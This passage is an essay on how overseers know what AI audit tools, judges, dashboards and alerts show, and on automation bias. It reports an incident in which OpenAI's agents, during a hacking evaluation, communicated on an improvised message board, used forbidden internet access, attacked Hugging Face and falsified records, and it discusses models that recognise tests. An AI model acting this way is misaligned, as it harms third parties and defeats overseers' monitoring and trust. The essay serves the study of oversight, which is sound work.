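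Durán writes that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. This definition is plausible only for a belief that rests on the output alone. Taken literally, it would mean that an overseer who reads a flagged transcript and finds an obvious lie isn't justified in believing the flag if the judge is unreliable.

### Objections to relying on outside evidence

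Durán concedes that developers can raise a program's measured accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting its settings. He therefore demands other evidence as well, including compliance with scientific standards. This helps only if the vendor doesn't control that evidence too.

Indicators also go out of date and may hold only in one place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments that reportedly suited American hospitals, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Durán accepts that justification is provisional and that an algorithm may be reliable only in some places. He offers no rule for weighing indicators that conflict, such as a good record in tests and a bad one in use.

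The philosopher Ramón Alvarado raised further objections in 2026. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) summarise and answer several of them in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. One objection is that a system's internal features matter to whether we should believe it. They don't deny this. They reply that knowing the internals can contribute to the case for reliability, though it is often optional.

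The reply works better for judges than for targets. People can measure a judge's errors by reading the transcripts it labelled, without inspecting its internals. But a target that recognises tests may behave well in all of them, so a good test record could be misleading. Evidence from its internal activity that it suspected a test without saying so would then be a reason to doubt that record, one that ordinary audits could not provide, however many were run.

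Another objection arises when a judge is used under conditions that differ from those of its test. Suppose a vendor validated the judge on customer-service conversations, the overseer's company reworded the judge's instructions, and the judge then correctly labelled a conversation about a bank transfer. It is unclear how much the vendor's test supports this label and whose competence deserves the credit. Ferrario and colleagues answer that developers should report many indicators in checklists that others can contest. A checklist would help to assign responsibility by showing who tested what, but it would not settle whether the old test covers the reworded judge, so somebody would have to run a new one.

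Alvarado also argues that opacity makes failures hard to diagnose from outside. Ferrario and colleagues respond by including monitoring, escalation procedures and control of updates among the indicators. With these, an overseer can discover that a judge has started to miss lies, but may still not know why, or whether a small change to the judge's instructions would fix it.

### When other people rely on the overseer

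The overseer's employer usually sees her conclusion but not the judge's labels. Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism to this situation. On their account, a third party is justified in believing what a person and an AI system jointly predict if and only if the person's interaction with the system is a reliable process for that task. The employer therefore needs to know how accurate the judge is and how the overseer uses it, including what she does when she disagrees with it.

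One indicator is complementarity, which means that the two together make fewer errors than either would alone:

team error < the smaller of (human error, AI error)

Complementarity, where a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, is not necessary for reliability, because no team can outperform a perfect judge. It is not sufficient either, because two poor readers may do better together and still be wrong half the time. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams did not, on average, beat the better of the person and the AI.

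They also propose subtracting the cost of the interaction:

net gain = reduction in error − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest reduction in error that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose the judge alone mislabels 50 of 1,000 transcripts, the overseer alone mislabels 80, and together they mislabel 30. If working together takes 40 hours, it prevents 20 errors compared with the judge alone, or one every two hours. That would be worthwhile for a company that requires at least one prevented error per day, but not for one that requires one per hour. Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish λ and their reasons for choosing it, since it determines which checks they skip.

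### What practitioners and investigators ask for

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked four people who evaluate AI systems in online commerce what they would need before acting on an audit. In sessions of about an hour, the practitioners tried to make a shopping assistant fail, read records of audits by 71 students, and explored a dashboard summarising those audits.

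The practitioners wanted to see what the auditors had tested as well as what had gone wrong. The dashboard also lets users open unsuccessful attacks, so they can distinguish five model failures in ten attempts from five in 500. One practitioner asked who had taken part and what the label "safety" included. The other three prioritized problems differently, so a single ranking would have served some of them badly. One began with the most common failures and asked whether they came from the model or from a missing moderation filter. Another would have reported any privacy or fairness problem, however rare, and the third looked at severity before frequency.

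The practitioners also wanted reproducible runs. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack after developers had changed the assistant. Another described a cycle of testing, fixing, rerunning and comparing.

When the target's behaviour varies, a single failed replay of an attack is weak evidence that a fix worked. If the attack worked 30% of the time before the fix, one replay would fail 70% of the time even if the fix had changed nothing. The overseer would need nine failures in a row before the chance of seeing that result with a useless fix fell below 5%. Developers may also have blocked only the attack's exact wording, so the overseer would need to test new variants too.

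Finally, the practitioners wanted to evaluate the auditing agents themselves. They asked when the agents' attack strategies were last updated and whether they included current techniques. One practitioner worried that generated prompts "converge upon averages" and so explore too little. Park and colleagues add that the number of failures found may fall only because the attack generator is out of date.

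Four interviews in one industry can't show how common these requests are, and the practitioners were responding to a prototype the researchers had built. The study also didn't test whether meeting the requests would lead to better decisions. But each request corresponds to a problem that other researchers have measured, such as how strongly an auditor's scores depend on what it reads.

METR asks for more, because it wants to explain serious incidents. It published its proposals after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR thinks independent investigators should be able to:

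- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened;
- interview the developer's staff;
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For deeper investigations, METR also recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

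The practitioners mainly want to know what fails and whether a fix has worked. METR also wants to know why the model misbehaved and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Nothing on METR's list requires following a model's computation step by step, which fits computational reliabilism. But training data and ablation tests can reveal causes that a record of the model's performance leaves out, so the list also partly supports Alvarado. A company that only buys an assistant will rarely get this kind of access, so its overseer must rely on investigators who have it.

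### The minimum record for one reading

An overseer who only needs to assess one figure can reasonably ask for much less. The table lists what a company should store with each reading, such as the 3%, and how each item affects whether she knows what the figure seems to show.

| Item | What to store | Condition of knowledge it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and model versions | The exact versions of the target, auditor, judge and audit software, with the date of the run | Reliability in cases like this one, because error rates measured on another version may not apply |
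| Prompts | The target's system prompt, the seed instructions, the auditor's other materials and the judge's definitions | Validity, because they determine what the label refers to |
| Settings | The harness, turn limit, temperature, cutoff and treatment of missing scores | Safety, because she can test whether a small change would have produced a different figure |
| Transcripts | Every conversation with its scores, including those the judge passed or refused to score | Absence of defeaters, because she can look for misread, missing or unrealistic cases |
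| Known error rates | The detection rate and false-alarm rate, how many cases people checked, how they chose them, and who did the checking | Grounds for trusting the tool, and reliability if the checked cases resemble the present ones |

An overseer can also use these items together. If the rate falls from 3% to 2% after an update, she can run the old judge, with its old instructions and settings, on the new transcripts. If she still gets about 2%, a change in the judge doesn't explain the fall. She can then compare the two sets of seed instructions to see whether the audit has become easier.

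The dates and versions would also have shown that the dashboard stopped updating in the spring. Error rates alone would not have revealed this, because the judge might have been accurate about the assistant's earlier version.

Park and colleagues recommend that the record also show which parts an AI agent wrote and what the human auditor accepted or changed. Otherwise an overseer might count an agent's finding and a person's unedited approval of it as two independent judgments.

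Transcripts take up little storage, since a thousand of them at 20,000 tokens each come to roughly 80 megabytes of plain text. Privacy is a larger obstacle if the transcripts come from real customers, because a company may have to remove personal details or let only a few people read the originals. If the company removes details, the overseer needs to know what was removed, because a deleted account balance may be the fact that shows whether the assistant lied.

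Even with a complete record, an overseer may be unable to repeat a run, because the provider may withdraw the judge model. People or a newer judge model can still score the stored transcripts, but the overseer needs separate error rates for the newer model.

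## What dashboards and alerts show and leave out

Few overseers will open the full record behind a reading every day. On a typical day, an overseer sees the 3% reading, a chart of the past month and a list of alerts. She reads transcripts only if something on the screen gives her a reason to, so she may never notice problems that the display leaves out.

### What a total discards

A total gives every case the same weight, however serious it is. Suppose a dashboard shows that 3% of conversations were flagged, 30 in all. In 29 of them, the assistant exaggerated how quickly a refund would arrive, and in the other it told a customer that her lapsed home insurance was still valid. The dashboard would show the same 3% if all 30 were about refunds.

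Rare failures can also be too few to trigger an alert. Suppose the assistant, now in service, handles 20,000 conversations a day, and the judge usually flags 600 of them. The standard deviation is about 24 (the square root of 20,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), so an engineer sets the alert three standard deviations higher, at 672 flags. One day a fault makes the assistant tell 40 customers that their lapsed insurance is valid. The judge flags about 640 conversations, which is too few to trigger the alert. A separate count of false statements about insurance, normally zero, would have revealed the fault within hours, but the company can keep such counts only for problems that somebody has thought of.

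Totals also leave out the order and timing of events. If one coding agent edits a file and then runs the tests, and another runs the tests before editing the file, a dashboard would show "1 edit, 1 test run, all tests passed" for both, although only the first agent tested its final code. Thirty flags spread evenly over a month give the same monthly total as 30 flags in the hour after an update.

Finally, a total doesn't show who was affected. If 950 of the 1,000 conversations were in English and 50 in Polish, the judge might have flagged 10 of the English ones (about 1%) and 20 of the Polish ones (40%). The 30 flagged conversations could also have come from 30 customers or from one customer who returned repeatedly with the same problem. The overseer can find this out only if the log includes the language and a customer identifier for each conversation.

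### Indicators and states

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. A light on the control panel went out when the control system signalled the valve to close, whether or not the valve closed. The operators saw the light go out and concluded that the valve had shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before somebody closed a backup valve, and part of the reactor core melted.

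The operators took the light as an indicator of the valve's position. The light was working correctly, but it showed only that the signal had been sent. Another instrument showed that the pipe behind the valve was unusually hot, which could have corrected the mistake, but the operators attributed the heat to a leak they already knew about.

Displays of AI agents' work have the same weakness. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, a program that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the cart held three items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

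The overseer can ask of each item on her dashboard what event makes it appear.

| Display | What makes it appear | State the overseer cares about |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund issued" | The assistant sent a request to the payment system | The customer has the money |
| "Tests passed" | The code gave the results that the tests expect | The code does what its users need |
| "Reviewed by a person" | Somebody clicked a button | Somebody read enough to find a fault |
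| "No alerts" | No total crossed its limit | Nothing has gone wrong |

A lack of alerts is especially ambiguous because a broken monitor sends none either. The company can check for this by giving the monitor a conversation with an obvious lie every morning. If no alert arrives, the monitor has failed. An alert shows that the monitor is running and can catch obvious lies, but not that it would catch a subtle one.

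### More alerts than people can read

More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Alerts about an AI system usually arrive more slowly, but there can still be more of them than people can review.

If a company's tools raise 10,000 alerts a month and each takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes more than 830 hours. Two full-time reviewers have about 320 hours a month, enough for 3,840 alerts, so the backlog grows by 6,160 every month. After three months, a new alert would wait nearly five months for a review if the reviewers took alerts in order.

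A long transcript takes about an hour to read, so a reviewer with five minutes has to decide from an excerpt or a summary. Whoever selects the excerpt strongly influences her decision.

The company could raise the cutoff so that fewer conversations trigger an alert. Suppose the 10,000 alerts include 200 real cases of deception (most alerts about rare behaviour are false). With a higher cutoff, the tools raise only 3,000 alerts, which include 150 of the real cases. The reviewers can now read every alert, and the dashboard looks better because alerts have fallen by 70%, but the other 50 real cases no longer appear anywhere.

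Reviewing 3,840 alerts chosen at random from the original set would avoid this blind spot, but would include only about 77 of the real cases. It works better for the reviewers to read the 3,000 alerts above the higher cutoff, then use their remaining time to read 840 chosen at random from the 7,000 below it. They can expect to find about six real cases among those 840, from which they can estimate that roughly 50 are below the higher cutoff.

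### What people can tell from a display of an agent's work

An alert often leads the overseer to a display of a single run, with the agent's steps, short summaries and perhaps screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors in such displays. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

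In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once using Magentic-UI's ordinary display, which lists every step. They got a wrong result in 16 of the 31 attempts that finished. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed. Many participants found the display too wordy or repetitive.

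The second study tested three kinds of summary by asking participants whether the agent's answer in a finished run was right. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right web page without showing that it misread the price there.

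For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps and compared this new display with the ordinary one. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. Judging by the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. They found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds on average, compared with 271), although in such a small study this could be chance.

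The new display did make participants more confident in their mistakes. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist contributed. Like the light at Three Mile Island, a tick was easy to misread, in this case as showing that a requirement had been met. The researchers had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a tick.

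### Checks that could not have found the fault

Overseers can also test an agent's work themselves, but a test can reveal a fault only if the fault affects the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the study's automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers told participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

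In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants repaired the hidden fault in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result (39%). The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
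|---|---|
| Checked the code in some way beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked for a problem related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the hidden fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

They repaired two more faults in other ways, one by reading and editing the code directly. A company dashboard that tracked how often people carried out their own checks would show 92% for this study, even though most of the faults remained.

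The company would not have learned of the fault from the participants' confidence ratings either. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. But repairing a fault also takes time, so they may have spent longer because they had found the fault, rather than the reverse.

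The study also shows how a total can hide the effect of order. Each participant had two other tasks in which the automatic checks failed visibly. Overall, participants repaired about 40% of the hidden faults whether these came before or after such a failure, which suggests that the failure did not make them more careful. But they repaired 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task without any fault came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the evidence that their caution wore off is weak.

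Dissanayake and colleagues used short tasks with planted faults, and the repair rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. The 39% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many faults people would catch in ordinary work. More generally, a record of checking is weak evidence unless it includes what the person checked for.

Professional developers take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 users of coding agents, most of them experienced programmers and 12 from one company. One shortcut they describe is treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Anyone who did this in the experiment with hidden faults would have accepted every fault.

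The interviews also show that oversight can begin before a dashboard has anything to display. Developers configured agents in advance, planned the work with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. A company that limits what an agent can do has fewer actions to monitor, but someone still has to check that the limits hold.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several warnings staff had before learning that the company's own agents were involved.

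| Date | Warning | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The evaluations and training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool reported suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
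| 5 July | Monitoring systems raised an alert after a shared software service failed | Responders found that somebody had gained administrator access, took the service offline and made repairs, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Staff investigated and stopped the evaluation |

The June and July alerts were accurate, and staff investigated them. On 27 June, responders discovered that agents were using the message board. But when staff dealt with the failed service more than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. Some employees had information that would have changed the meaning of the new alert, but it had not reached those leaders. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some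 early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The alert that led to the halt concerned a different problem, the agents' activity in OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. OpenAI realised that its agents were probably the attackers only on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence.

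OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so under this rule staff would probably have stopped the run on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe.

The rule will be hard to maintain if there are too many severe alerts. If staff received 20 a day and resolved only 15 of them in time, they would have to pause work five times a day. They might then want to label fewer cases "severe", which would bring back the problem of the raised cutoff.

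OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after learning what had happened. An overseer would also want to know how many harmless runs would have triggered a page that week. An earlier page would have helped only if staff had then stopped the evaluation, and they did not stop it after the alert on 27 June.

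### How outside investigators read the records

OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both outside AI safety organisations, spend six days at the company investigating how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records and select passages for them to read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they often had to rely on the agents'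 conclusions because the passages were hard to understand without their context.

Some of those conclusions were wrong. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human could have done the work in the time available.

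The analysis agents may also have biased the investigators' overall impression. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one did not make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that took part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected any.

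The records were incomplete. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Agents had also falsified some of the records.

These limits affect some findings more than others. The investigators could test their estimate of missing activity on a random sample, and others with access to the records could repeat that test. An account of why the agents joined the attack depends more on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them. More records also led the investigators to reinterpret a recurring name in the messages, which they first took for a phase of a project and learned only on their third visit referred to an agent.

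The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the claims in the company's technical report. Their work therefore does not independently confirm which alerts staff received or why nobody stopped the evaluation in June.

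## Why people accept what the tool says

An overseer can have a well-designed display and access to every transcript and still accept a wrong reading. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a failed transfer has gone through, and the judge doesn't flag the conversation. The overseer could open the transcript and see the failed transfer in message 14, but she moves on because there is no flag. This is automation bias, which means following an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence oneself.

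### Errors of commission and omission

Much of the early research concerned pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues that simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that wasn't burning, and 75% of them did so although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

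The pilots made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong cue. The overseer who skipped the unflagged conversation made an error of omission, which means failing to act because no cue appeared. She would have made an error of commission if the judge had wrongly flagged an honest conversation and she had reported it as deceptive without reading it.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. In a paper the following year, the researchers attributed this tendency, called automation bias, mainly to people's habit of saving mental effort, and only slightly to the belief that computers make better decisions.

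In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more emphasis on trust, treating automation bias and complacency as results of trusting an automated system too much. Complacency means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a system runs automatically than when they control it by hand. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the review also found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action and when it gives no confidence level for each case. An alert that reads "escalate this conversation", with no probability attached, has both features.

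### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use these two explanations to distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a person follows the cue without looking at evidence that contradicts it, as when an overseer never opens message 14. In the strong form, the person looks at the evidence and follows the cue anyway, as when an overseer opens message 14, sees the failed transfer and concludes that the judge must know better.

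Both forms of automation bias require that the person had real access to the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise her role requires could recognise it with reasonable effort. If a reviewer misses a lie in the middle of a long transcript because she had only five minutes to read it, that isn't automation bias, and the remedy is to give her fewer transcripts.

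David Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation of electronic prescribing. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with no software support. The students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have corrected the advice.

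The evidence for the strong form is harder to interpret. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 cases, they switched from their own independent estimate to a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases, but in the other 38 (7% of all estimates) it replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

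A sceptic could call all 67 switches reasonable, since a pathologist who is unsure of her estimate may sensibly prefer that of a system with a good record, even if the system is sometimes wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the user is. They describe a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but accepts the AI's high-risk rating, even though he knows that the system's data include too few people with such incomes.

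The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, but less so for the pathologists. A bad result doesn't show that a decision was unreasonable. Without knowing how confident the pathologists were, or what they knew about the AI's weaknesses, we can't tell how many of the 38 switches involved too much trust.

An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues gives clearer evidence. Participants saw another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among participants who thought the other player was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

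### An audit by 71 students

Park and colleagues studied what happens when AI tools assist human auditors. In an experiment, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. About half used the AI help first. Most of the students had never tested an AI system this way. The researchers also interviewed practitioners who had examined the students' audits.

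When the students had AI help, a scenario generator proposed messages that might make the assistant fail. After the conversation, a detector flagged possible failures, classified them and rated their severity, and a report generator wrote a draft. The students could ignore the proposals, reject the flags and rewrite the drafts.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to cause a failure | 248 | 310 |
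| Attempts that students counted as successful | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Attempts rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The average hides large differences between students. With AI help, 30 did better and six did worse, while 35 had no success either way.

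Some students seem to have learned new methods from the scenario generator, as well as using the attacks it suggested. Its suggestions succeeded in 34 of 178 attempts (19.1%). In the same sessions, attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded in 17 of 132 attempts (12.9%), compared with 4.4% of the attacks they wrote in sessions without AI. Several students said the suggestions had given them ideas. But six said they were drawn towards the generator's style, and one wondered whether seeing examples early had limited their own thinking.

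These success rates depend on the students' own verdicts, because no independent expert checked the assistant's replies. Park and colleagues acknowledge that students may have found more failures with AI help, or that the detector and the drafts may have made them more willing to call a reply a failure. To distinguish these explanations, experts would have to judge the replies without knowing which came from assisted sessions.

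The students changed little of what the later tools produced. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. In 264 of these (96%), the student's final report gave the failure the same category as the detector did, and in 222 (81%) it gave the same severity. The tool could provide a draft for 160 reports, and students submitted 150 of these without edits. One student said that with AI help they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

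### Why agreement does not prove bias

A 96% match could result from automation bias or from careful auditing. If the detector and a student each chose the right category 98% of the time, they would agree on at least 96% of cases even without seeing each other's answers. Likewise, a student who reads a draft, finds it accurate and submits it unchanged has done the job properly.

The students also didn't accept everything. They counted only 51 of the 310 assisted attempts as successful, although the detector had flagged 275. For at least 224 flagged attempts, they either rejected the flag or meant something different by a successful attack. Some may have judged a flag trivial and left its category and severity unchanged. Several complained that the detector flagged harmless replies.

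To detect bias, researchers need cases where they know the tool is wrong. Suppose a detector gives the wrong category for 11 of 275 flags. A student who copies every answer agrees with the detector 100% of the time, and one who corrects every mistake agrees 96% of the time. The difference is much clearer on the 11 wrong answers, where the first student corrects none and the second corrects all of them.

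People also accept mistakes from other people, so the comparison group matters too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. The researchers randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI. They measured the gap between each expert's revised mark and an objective rating. More than 1,300 Greek teachers took part, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*.

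When the score was too harsh, the average error teachers left uncorrected was 22% larger if the score was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers apparently took harshness from an AI as a sign of competence, since their views of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically explained more than half of the effect.

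The scores were identical, so a difference in accuracy can't explain this result. The 22% measures only the extra effect of the AI label, and teachers may also have deferred to the wrong scores they thought came from colleagues. If the pattern holds for AI judges, overseers will be slow to correct a strict judge's false alarms, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Teachers said they distrusted AI but still accepted its harsh grading mistakes (Dolan, 2026). According to Monash Business School, younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. An employer that chose overseers for their confidence with technology could therefore end up with the people most likely to defer to the tool.

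### People who trust the tool too little

Researchers have found the opposite problem in other experiments. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. They measured accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the AI was confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain.

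The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, but they made two mistakes. They gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own evidence, although both came partly from the same X-ray. An overseer can make the second mistake too. Suppose the judge rates deception four times as likely as honesty because of one ambiguous sentence, and the overseer reads the same sentence and reaches the same odds. If she multiplies the two as though they were independent, she gets odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of deception. But both rest on the same sentence, which supports odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%.

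The same thing happened when Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 1,501 members of the American public to judge whether statements were true. Each participant saw 30 statements, along with GPT-4o's probability that each was true. They could search the web, earned more for accurate answers, and learned the right answer after each statement. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely were true, and had explained this to participants.

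Participants were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right about 62% of the time, so their own knowledge or research helped. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%. This reduced the quality of their own evidence only slightly.

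Both studies use a model of how people combine evidence, which one can write as:

final odds = (odds from the AI)^*a* × (strength of own evidence)^*b*

If the two sources are independent, a person who combines them correctly has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Suppose a judge gives odds of 9 to 1 that a conversation is deceptive, and what the overseer notices in the transcript is twice as likely if the conversation is honest. The correct final odds are 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 to 1, or an 82% probability of deception. If she gives the judge too little weight, with *a* = 0.5, she gets 60%. If she is overconfident in her own evidence, with *b* = 2, she gets 69%.

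In the model that best fit the radiology study's data, radiologists gave too little weight to the AI. The fact-checkers weighed the AI about correctly, but they were too confident in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

### How both findings can hold

People can rely on a tool too much when they gather evidence and too little when they weigh it. An overseer who sees a high-confidence label from the judge may only skim the transcript. If her impression then conflicts with the label, she may trust her impression more than a hasty reading deserves. Weak automation bias concerns the skimming, and the weights *a* and *b* describe how she then combines the label with her own impression.

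The studies also cover different cases. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 conversations and gets 900 right. The overseer wrongly overrules 150 of the correct labels and accepts 40 of the 100 wrong ones, although the transcripts plainly contradict them. She makes 190 mistakes, whereas accepting every label would have produced 100. A researcher who examined all 1,000 labels would conclude that she trusts the judge too little, while one who examined only the wrong labels would find 40 cases of automation bias.

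Both conclusions would be correct, but neither shows whether her work is worthwhile. She prevented 60 mistakes and introduced 150, so her checks do more good than harm only if a mistake she prevents would have been more than two and a half times as harmful as one she introduces. That is plausible if she catches serious lies and her own mistakes only send honest conversations for another review.

A tool can also improve people's work overall and still mislead them when it is wrong. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias* that most research on clinical decision support systems finds they improve performance, although people often fail to recognise the new errors these systems introduce.

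### Whether deference destroys knowledge

Suppose an overseer would accept any figure her dashboard showed. It correctly shows a rate of 3%, and the tool that produced the figure is reliable. There is a good case that she knows the rate, because her belief came from a reliable process and she has no reason to doubt it. A driver who learns of a traffic jam from Google Maps is in the same position, even if she has never questioned a warning. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system performs much better than people at a task they can't verify.

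The argument against saying she knows is that she responds only to the display. If an empty log had made the dashboard show 0%, she would have believed that too. Whether she still knows depends on how easily such a fault could have happened. If engineers test the dashboard every morning and it has rarely failed, her belief is safe, because she would still have been right in nearly all similar situations. If the log is empty every other week, her belief is true only by luck. She can therefore defer to the tool and still have knowledge, but that knowledge depends entirely on the tool and the people who maintain it.

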